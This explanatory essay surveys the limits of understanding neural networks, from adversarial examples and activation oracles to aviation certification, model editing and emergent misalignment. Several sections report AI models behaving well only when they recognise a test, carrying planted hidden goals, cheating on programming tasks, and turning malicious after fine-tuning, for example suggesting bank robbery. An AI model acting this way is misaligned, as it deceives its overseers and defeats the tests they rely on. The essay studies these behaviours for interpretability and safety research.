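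Mario Krenn studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he expects computers to produce solutions in physics, probably soon, that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles, and he calls it the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

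Breaking a long solution into pieces would help, but if the solution relies on an unfamiliar concept, every piece might contain that concept, and a physicist would still have to learn it before any of the pieces made sense.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provided some of the earliest evidence that a network can rely on something people don't notice. Altering a photograph of a dog too slightly for a person to see can make a network classify it as a cat. Researchers call these altered photographs adversarial examples, and many regarded them as a sign that networks rely on meaningless quirks.

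In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exploit features that are useful for the task. They define a feature as a number f(x) computed from an image x. Each image has a label y, which is +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image.

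Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 on every dog and −0.1 on every cat. It classifies every image correctly, and the average of y·f(x), the label (+1 for dogs, −1 for cats) times the measurement, is 0.1. If a small change to the image can shift the measurement by 0.3, the worst-case average is −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust. The shape of the ears might measure +1 or −1 and be right only 90% of the time. Its average is 0.8, and the same shift lowers it only to 0.5, so this feature is robust. Training a network only for accuracy still rewards it for using the texture.

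To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs in ten classes and picked a new class for each one at random. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to the new class, then gave it that label. To a person, these looked like ordinary photographs with random labels. A new network trained only on them classified 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for ordinary training. In a harder version, every class received the label of the next one, so anything visible in the pictures suggested the wrong label, and the network still classified 44% of the test photographs correctly.

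In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether these features are real patterns in the world that human eyes and brains miss, or artefacts of the way networks process images. Artefacts can be informative too. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the sun was, but a scientist would be wrong to take it for an object in the sky.

Later results have mostly weakened the case for real patterns. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are plain errors. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues tested the features from Ilyas's experiment in networks trained without labels, for instance to fill in missing parts of an image. The features had worked well for classifiers but were of little use in these networks, whereas ordinary visible features remained useful. If Ilyas's features were simply properties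 of cats and dogs, other kinds of training should benefit from them too.

Such changes can slightly influence people too. Also in 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Even when the picture contained no cat, people picked the copy altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance. Calling the changes "invisible" is therefore a little too strong, though nobody could have described what they were responding to.

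### Translating activations into sentences

Teaching people a network's concepts through examples takes a lot of an expert's time, and few networks have puzzles that can serve as examples. A quicker approach is to train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the three kinds of material in the standard training recipe:

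- conversations in which the right answer depends on the activations
- yes-or-no classification tasks
- stretches of activations from ordinary text, for which the oracle has to predict the words that came before or after

The last kind needs no human labels, because the text contains the answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that training on a wider mixture of tasks consistently improved results, even on questions very different from those in training.

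One test used a model trained to play Taboo, in which it had to make the user guess a secret word without saying it. An oracle could name both the goal of the game and the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations. But activations also preserve much of the text that produced them, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any good reader could, without revealing anything about how the model works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes this as a major obstacle to evaluating the method. Keeping the secret word out of the conversation doesn't entirely remove the problem, because hints about leaves and branches would still give it away.

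Anthropic's natural language autoencoders consist of two language models trained together (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close to the original, so the descriptions are checked without anyone having to supply correct ones. A sparse autoencoder works in a similar way, but its intermediate step is a list of dictionary entries that a person still has to label, rather than text.

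Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are useful by giving them to AI agents assigned to investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

A close reproduction shows that the description contained the information needed to reconstruct the activations, but not that it explains anything. The model computes its activations from its input, so the second model could recompute them from a description that simply repeated the input. The check therefore has the same weakness as the tests of oracles, although a description that left out something important would produce a less accurate reproduction.

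Both methods are also limited to existing words. If a network has a concept for which people have no word, a translator can write a long paraphrase or choose the nearest familiar term, which may hide how the concept differs from it, as "sentiment" did. Neologism learning does not yet solve this problem, because the models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments can read a new word but not write one.

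The words in a description may not even have their ordinary meanings. Two models that learn together don't need to use English the way people do, as long as the second can use what the first writes. Checking the descriptions with a third model might not reveal this, since "lack" shortened the answers of a model that had never been trained on it. Human readers would have to test each description by using it to predict what the network does next and seeing how often they were right.

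## Confidence and prediction without an explanation

A good description of a network lets people predict what the network will do. Without one, they have to judge the network by what it has already done, mostly by its test results. Test results can justify a fair amount of confidence, which can be calculated.

### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and each test is an independent random draw from those inputs. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

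(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about one in a thousand. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

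The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so it works just as well for a network that nobody understands. But the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose no test photograph shows fog, but 1% of the photographs in use do, and the network fails on half of those. Three million tests without a failure would give a bound of one in a million, while the real failure rate would be one in two hundred. Testers can also easily overestimate how independent their tests are, since a million video frames from one afternoon's drive amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. The bound also doesn't apply when an attacker searches for inputs that make the network fail.

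Littlewood and Strigini applied this argument to ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), before today's networks existed. They were responding to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years.

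They also considered an engineer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, treating every rate as equally plausible, and then watches it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. So a program with a clean record of 1,000 hours has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. To be confident of a million hours after such a short test, the engineer must have been nearly that confident beforehand.

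That prior confidence must rest on evidence such as knowledge of how the program works or how carefully people built it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with testing helps, but not enough to reach the most demanding targets. Engineers have even less of this evidence for a trained network, because there is no design to read.

### Why a requirement cannot reach a weight

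*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes two safety standards that treat statistical evidence with caution. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on statistical reliability models because the available ones did not produce results that deserve confidence.

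Aviation relies heavily on tracing instead. Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning if it descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones, such as reading the altitude, reading the position of the wheels and checking both against the warning conditions. Programmers write code for each one, and testers write tests for it. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to particular lines of code, and trace code back to the requirement. Tracing back matters because it exposes code that no requirement calls for. If the tests for all the requirements leave some lines unused, either a requirement is missing or the lines shouldn't be there.

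A network passes this check too easily. The code that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a handful of tests will execute every line. But everything specific to the task is in the weights, which can't be traced to individual requirements. Training changes each weight to reduce the error on many examples at once, so one weight may serve several requirements, a small part of one, or none. Because the requirements don't specify individual weights, engineers can't use them to identify which weights to delete.

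The requirement itself may also be incomplete. A specification states what a system must do precisely enough that people can check the system against it. To meet that standard, "detect every pedestrian" would need a definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Developers use a neural network partly because they can't write that definition, so they give the network training examples instead.

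The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that developers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking down requirements. It added that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. EASA had already listed "limits to human comprehension" among the challenges in its 2024 guidance, and noted there that some applicants were moving back towards systems built from explicit rules because of high safety standards.

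### What aviation regulators ask for instead

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which moves much of the checking from the finished mechanism to the way developers produce it. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and up again through testing. EASA (2021), in a report with the company Daedalean, describes a W, with a second descent and ascent for learning. Simplified, it runs like this:

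1. Set the requirements for the learned component.
2. Collect, prepare and check the data.
3. Plan the learning process, train the model and verify the result.
4. Convert the trained model into the form that will run on the aircraft, and verify that version too.
5. Check the data and the learning independently, then check the component against its requirements.

The September paper adds that an authority might ask an applicant how the developers selected and labeled the data, whether the evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions as well as normal ones, and how the operator will notice if performance gets worse. The developer also has to declare an operational domain, the conditions in which the system may be used. This requirement is a sensible response to the weakness of the 3/n bound, because the developer must state which inputs the tests represent.

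EASA is still developing its rules on AI for aviation. It published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA's summary describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. On 3 June 2026 the agency released a third version of its technical guidance for comment. According to EASA's announcement, this version also covers systems that learn by trial and error, and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

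*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on how to meet them. A key remaining problem is tracing how the operational domain of the whole system leads to the conditions set for the learned component, and from there to the network itself. Even a complete record of this kind would not explain what happens inside the network. It would show that the developers chose their data well and followed their plan, and a regulator would have to infer from this that the resulting mechanism is sound.

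### Equal scores, different behaviour

That inference has a known weak point, because the same plan and the same data can produce networks that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that differ in ways that matter in use but score equally well on the usual test, which uses held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

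They introduced it with a simple model of an epidemic that has only two adjustable numbers. One is how many people an infectious person infects per day at the start, and the other is the share of infectious people who recover per day. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate equal to the difference between the two. With invented figures:

| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per infectious person per day | 0.4 | 0.3 |
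| Share recovering per day | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Highest share of people infectious at once | 15% | 30% |

Someone who fits the model to the first few weeks of cases can't tell A from B, although B needs twice as many hospital beds at its peak. More data from the same weeks wouldn't help. The fitting procedure will still return one answer, which may depend on the starting values.

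Large networks have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so networks with different settings can score almost the same on one test and differently on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on altered ones, such as pixelated images. The team found similar effects in medical imaging, language processing, health records and genetics. For example, networks that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina performed differently on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

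The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the two "exclusive or" networks, which agreed on every case in the task and disagreed elsewhere. The practical lesson was to add stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some specified way. These tests help with changes that developers anticipate, such as different camera types or fog. But if a developer has trained fifty copies with equal scores, those scores give no basis for choosing the copy that will best handle a change nobody anticipated.

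### Orbits without gravity

A network might score almost perfectly because it has found the law that governs its data, and people could then reasonably expect it to cope with new problems under the same law. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths very accurately from geometric patterns. Isaac Newton's later law of gravity explained those paths and applied to many other problems too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts the planets' paths as well as Kepler did has anything like Newton's law inside it.

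Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. The training data contained only positions, recorded either weekly or every six months. On new solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Next they trained the network briefly on small amounts of data to output quantities that depend on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Under Newton's laws, these determine how the planets will move. A network that already represented its input in those terms should learn such tasks quickly and generalise sensibly to new cases. Instead, this network treated very similar situations differently and very different situations alike.

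They then tested whether the network could predict the force itself. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and three didn't contain the distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

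The comparison is somewhat unfair because the positions given to the network contain very little information about a planet's mass, which the force depends on. A light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass. In principle, one could infer the mass from the sun's slight wobble, but the network received positions in steps of about two million kilometres, and the wobble that Jupiter causes in our sun has a radius of about a third of that. This could explain much of the trouble with comparing forces across solar systems, but not the poor result along a single orbit, where the mass stays the same and only the distance changes.

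The odd formulas summarise the network's bad predictions after extra training, and nobody found them in its weights. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had rules of thumb for particular situations.

Their work on the board game Othello suggests how this happens. They took networks trained to predict moves and retrained them to output the board position. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Training a network to predict moves does little to make it distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. On new tasks, a transformer trained on millions of games gave no more consistent outputs for identical boards than one with no such training (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect).

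Networks that scored better on the test also did better on further tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour has more pieces. So how a network extends a few examples to new cases can provide information about its future performance that its ordinary score does not.

### Nanda's argument about reliability

Behavioural tests leave much open, especially when a capable model might behave well only while people are checking, so looking inside the model is the obvious next step. Neel Nanda once thought that interpretability was the only realistic way to be very sure that an advanced AI system was not deceiving people, but *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. He argued that people had noticed the deep flaws of behavioural tests but had not held interpretability to the same standard.

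Several of his reasons concern the tools, which make errors, miss things and have produced their best results on small or outdated models. Researchers also have no independent record of what a network is doing to check an explanation against. A model might even learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. The hardest problem he raises is showing that a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one would be strong evidence, but failing to find one could just mean that the researchers missed it.

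Suppose one model in ten has a hidden mechanism of this kind, and a search finds it 90% of the time when it is there and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to about 1.1%. That would be very useful, but we don't know the real detection rate. The closest measurements come from experiments in which one team deliberately trains a hidden goal into a model and another team, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it. It is uncertain how well the detection rate in those experiments applies to a goal nobody planted.

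One reader replied that a researcher who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Nanda was doubtful, because that part might still contain a very long list of small rules, each sensible alone, and he didn't know what could emerge from their combination.

He limits his conclusion to human research on systems far more capable than people, where he thinks no current method is highly reliable. He makes an exception for what large numbers of AIs doing research might discover. He also doesn't think the research should stop.

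### A second check that fails differently

Nanda argues for continuing because an imperfect internal check is useful if it fails on different occasions from the behavioural ones. If a behavioural test misses 10% of dangerous models and an internal test misses 20%, together they miss only 2%, provided the misses are independent. If the internal test misses every model that the behavioural test misses, adding it gains nothing.

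Software engineers learned to be careful about assuming that failures are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which people working separately wrote 27 programs for the same task. Across a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, presumably because some cases are hard for everybody.

In at least one case, an internal check worked where a behavioural one failed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers don't intend, had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested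 with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and took the difference as a direction. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The 3/n rule could not have detected this problem, because it assumes that the tests are drawn in the same way as the inputs in use, and the model could distinguish the two. A longer run without failures would only have looked more reassuring. The 8% doesn't predict behaviour after release either. Subtracting a direction may have side effects, and the DeepMind team says it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour really comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test. The result does show that the 0% could not be taken at face value, and finding this out required very little understanding of the model.

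### The turn to measurable tasks

By the end of 2025 Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models. The team chooses tasks where success would indicate progress on a problem that matters later. Examples include extracting a planted goal and finding a small change to a prompt that stops an unwanted behaviour.

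The team attributes the change partly to rapid progress in AI, which has given researchers much more interesting behaviour to study, and partly to disappointment with the results of ambitious reverse-engineering. Its case study is the sparse autoencoder. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks copy activations, but came to think it had learned little about whether they were useful. One proxy task tested prediction under distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing. The researchers expected a classifier built from a few readable dictionary entries to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one trained on the raw activations, but it generally didn't. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that the dictionaries are good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but work less well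 than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

The approach has its own risk, which is that a method tuned to a proxy may stop tracking the real goal. The team acknowledges this risk, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, emphasises it. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model privately writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss lies told without them. Another critic, commenting on the team's essay, doubts that researchers can choose important work by its expected payoff, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of a theory of mechanics before he had one.

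### Forecasts from the inside

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether describing a model's internals helps to predict its behaviour. The account of how Llama 3.1 8B counts months implies that activations copied from an ordinary sum should make the model name the matching month, and they tended to. But the account doesn't yet predict which month the model will name when it makes a mistake.

In the work on Llama 3.2 1B, by contrast, an observer who saw the model's improved representations of numbers might well have expected it to handle longer sums, but it could not. The readable classifiers likewise performed no better on unfamiliar inputs.

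Written descriptions of activations are harder to score. AI agents given Anthropic's natural language autoencoders were better at investigating a model trained to misbehave. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the model producing the description may make up thoughts. A forecast based on an invented thought could still come true if that model had inferred the behaviour from the text alone. A fair test would therefore have to compare these forecasts with forecasts made only from the investigated model's inputs and outputs.

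*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity, argues for keeping the larger goal. Gao compares working without understanding to fixing a program by switching settings until it runs again. The repair may hold, but nobody can tell which change will break it, whereas someone who knows why a method works is more likely to notice warning signs before it fails. He concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation his field can devise. He takes this as a reason to keep going, since progress on weaker measures is still possible.

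A commenter on Gao's essay replies that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. We can be fully certain of the answer to even a single question about the model only if nothing elsewhere in the network interferes. Another commenter, a mathematician, wonders whether every small region of the data might have its own valid explanation while no explanation covers all the data. Anyone predicting the network's behavior would then also need to know where the boundaries between regions lie. The orbit network, with its five formulas for five samples, behaved somewhat like this.

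## Repairing and changing a trained network

When a program does the wrong thing, a programmer finds the line that causes it, changes that line and works out what else the change will affect. Suppose the household with a switch at each end of its hall wants the light to be on when both switches are up as well. The programmer replaces `!=` with `or`. Anyone who reads the new line can see that the other three cases stay the same and that the comment above it is now out of date.

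A developer who has the difference network instead might train it further on the one case that needs to change, with inputs of 1 and 1 and a target of 1. For that input, both hidden units are off because their sums are exactly zero, where the rectifier bends. Software usually takes the slope there to be zero, so the gradient rule changes only the output unit's bias, which rises to 1. This corrects the case but also adds 1 to every other answer, so the light stays on for every input.

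| Switches | Wanted | Before | After training on the last case | After changing one weight by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The repair in the last column sets the weight from the second input to the first hidden unit to zero. A person can find this repair because the network has only six connection weights. In a network with billions of weights, developers have to use less precise methods.

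### Four ways to change a network

The most thorough method is to correct the data and retrain the network from new random weights. This is very expensive for a large language model, and the new network may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the repair, just as the equally good classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues differed from one another.

Fine-tuning starts from the trained network's weights. Developers collect a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, briefly train the network on them with the usual gradient rule, and test the result. Alternatively, they use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

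In weight editing, a developer calculates a change to a few chosen weights instead of putting the network through general training. Steering leaves all the weights unchanged. The developer picks a direction in the space of activations and adds a multiple of it to the activations at some layer every time the model runs. The developer can remove the effect by leaving out this addition.

All of these methods run into a difficulty that David Sculley and colleagues at Google called the CACE principle, "changing anything changes everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). If engineers alter one input to a learned model, training may change how the model uses all the others. Changes to the training data or settings may have the same effect. "Everything" is an exaggeration, since many of the effects are tiny. But developers can't tell in advance which ones will be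 tiny, so they have to test the whole network again, and an aviation authority has little reason to carry its approval over to the new weights.

Changing one behaviour of a trained network tends to change others because behaviours share weights. A training step moves every weight that contributed to the error, whatever else that weight does. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on a text that does simple maths in the voice of a pirate. The update strengthens features for maths and pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". A developer who wants only the maths might try deleting the pirate directions from the update. According to Goodfire, this fails because the model learns the pirate speech in the data another way.

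### Editing a single fact

Weight editing looks most like fixing a line of code. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for the place where a model stores a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, it gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
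2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the original activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers. If much of the lost probability returns, those activations carried the fact.

On average, tracing pointed to the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name. ROME therefore edits a matrix W in one of those layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that ROME treats W as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k\* is the list of activations that reaches W when the model reads "Space Needle". ROME uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes W so that k\* produces v\*.

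The simplest change that does this also alters the output for any other key k, by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*·k)/(k\*·k\*)

Here k\*·k means multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. If k\* is (1, 0), a key at right angles to it, (0, 1), keeps its old value. The key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the edit, even though it may belong to a different building. ROME reduces this leakage by using statistics on many other keys, but it can't remove the leakage for every key that overlaps with k\*.

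ROME still did far better than plain fine-tuning. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, fine-tuning always produced the new answer but led to wrong answers on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. ROME changed the intended fact, handled rephrased prompts and mostly preserved the answers about neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues took this success as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored facts.

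Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact, as they should if they replace the stored fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, where the editing method ROME is usually applied in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

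Those percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from the last layer being a bad place to edit. The high scores are surprising, though, because they mean that ROME can change a fact by editing layers where tracing finds little of it. Similarly, a programmer can make a program give the right answer by adding a line near the end that overrules an earlier one, without finding out where the old value came from.

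Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that were closer to tracing. In one version, the tracing result did help predict success, but always picking an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing result to choose.

Later work found other limits. A model edited to put the Space Needle in Paris should also put it in France. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that methods that edit weights got fewer than half of such linked facts right, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Repeated edits with ROME could also make a model collapse. Researchers traced that failure to an inconsistency in how ROME handled its keys and corrected it, and newer methods withstand more edits. The one described in *SUIT* (2025) held up much better over 5,000 edits than AlphaEdit, a strong competitor.

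The problem persisted in October 2026, at least for models that handle images as well as text. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply within 50 successive edits for every method tested. Two methods appeared stable over longer runs only because they left other knowledge intact; they increasingly failed to make the requested edits.

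### Two features for "green"

A natural way to choose a direction for steering is to pick a feature with the right label. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) shows how this can go wrong. It compares two features that are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and push the output towards words for green. Suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

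The label "green" was right for both features, but it left out that they feed different later features. The idle feature feeds features for colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then built ten groups of three to five look-alike features, where only one feature in each group would change the answer to a given prompt, and had a language model rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, the model scored 0.446 using the usual descriptions and 0.355 with the list of later features added. The better score is still closer to random than to perfect, and ten groups is a small sample. A developer who wants to steer a model mostly has to test each candidate.

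### From bad car advice to robbing a bank

Fine-tuning can produce much larger surprises. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

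OpenAI's researchers then found that fine-tuning on almost any kind of bad advice could make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated wrong answers to questions about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) shows how two of the models responded to a test prompt asking for ten quick ways to make money. The original model began its list with freelance work, while the copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice began with "Rob a bank", followed by a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

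Subtle mistakes in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones. The effect also appeared in a version of the model without safety training, so the loss of that training can't fully explain it. Reinforcement learning produced it too, although a grader's score carries far less information than a full written answer. Wang and colleagues took this as a hint that training can easily produce general malice, perhaps because the model already represents it.

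They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder of about 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of the original model:

1. Run the model on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and record how much each feature's average activation changes.
2. Keep the thousand features that rose most.
3. Steer the original model towards each one and see whether it becomes malicious. Steer the fine-tuned models away from it and see whether they recover.
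4. Read the passages that activate the features that pass.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fan fiction villains. OpenAI calls it the "toxic persona" or "misaligned persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Adding the persona feature's direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned copies. The suppression was more complete in the copy trained on insecure code than in the one trained on bad legal advice.

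The proposed mechanism begins with the model learning to imitate many kinds of character from ordinary text. A character who gives harmful advice makes bad answers about cars more probable, so strengthening that character reduces the training error. It also strengthens the character's other habits. Wang and colleagues note that people would describe the training task ("insecure code") and its result ("generally evil") in different words. Designers would treat the two as separate subjects, but they share a feature in the model.

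Further training quickly reversed the effect. About 120 examples of secure code brought the measured misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to practically zero, and a similar amount of good health advice brought it to 0.5%. The health advice seems to have suppressed the misalignment without fully undoing the insecure-code training, since that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

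### What hindsight adds

The first account was incomplete. In December 2025 Tom Dupré la Tour, who had worked on the original study, looked at the features whose activity had fallen most. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes one that is most active where the assistant's reply begins and in text that resembles ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every fine-tuned model without making the answers incoherent. So bad-advice training strengthens a villainous character and also weakens the helpful assistant. The original study could not have found the weakening because it ranked features by how much they rose.

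*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis in four other models, all openly available, and found broadly the same result. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of their responses. The paper also traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

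All this explains behaviour people already knew about. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared a model before and after a short, narrow round of training.

Some of it could have served as a warning, though. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the persona feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero on the misalignment test. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still in the top hundred. Someone reading that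 list might well have become suspicious. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists.

It is unclear whether anyone would have predicted the bank robbery. OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person might behave elsewhere. This rule of thumb fits the exception for educational code, since someone who writes flawed code for a security class isn't malicious. But a person who gives bad advice about brakes could be malicious, ignorant, careless or joking. The rule makes malice a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show which of these characters training will strengthen, and it is easy to pick the right one once the result is known.

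### Traces in unrelated text

A developer may not know what a model's last round of training was for, perhaps because somebody else did it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that developers can often find out from the weights. The 2025 paper runs 10,000 ordinary web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and averages the difference in activations over the first few word-pieces of each text. The average difference reflects the subject of the training even though the texts are unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating the difference into words gives "Culinary", and steering the model with the difference fills its answers to unrelated questions with recipes.

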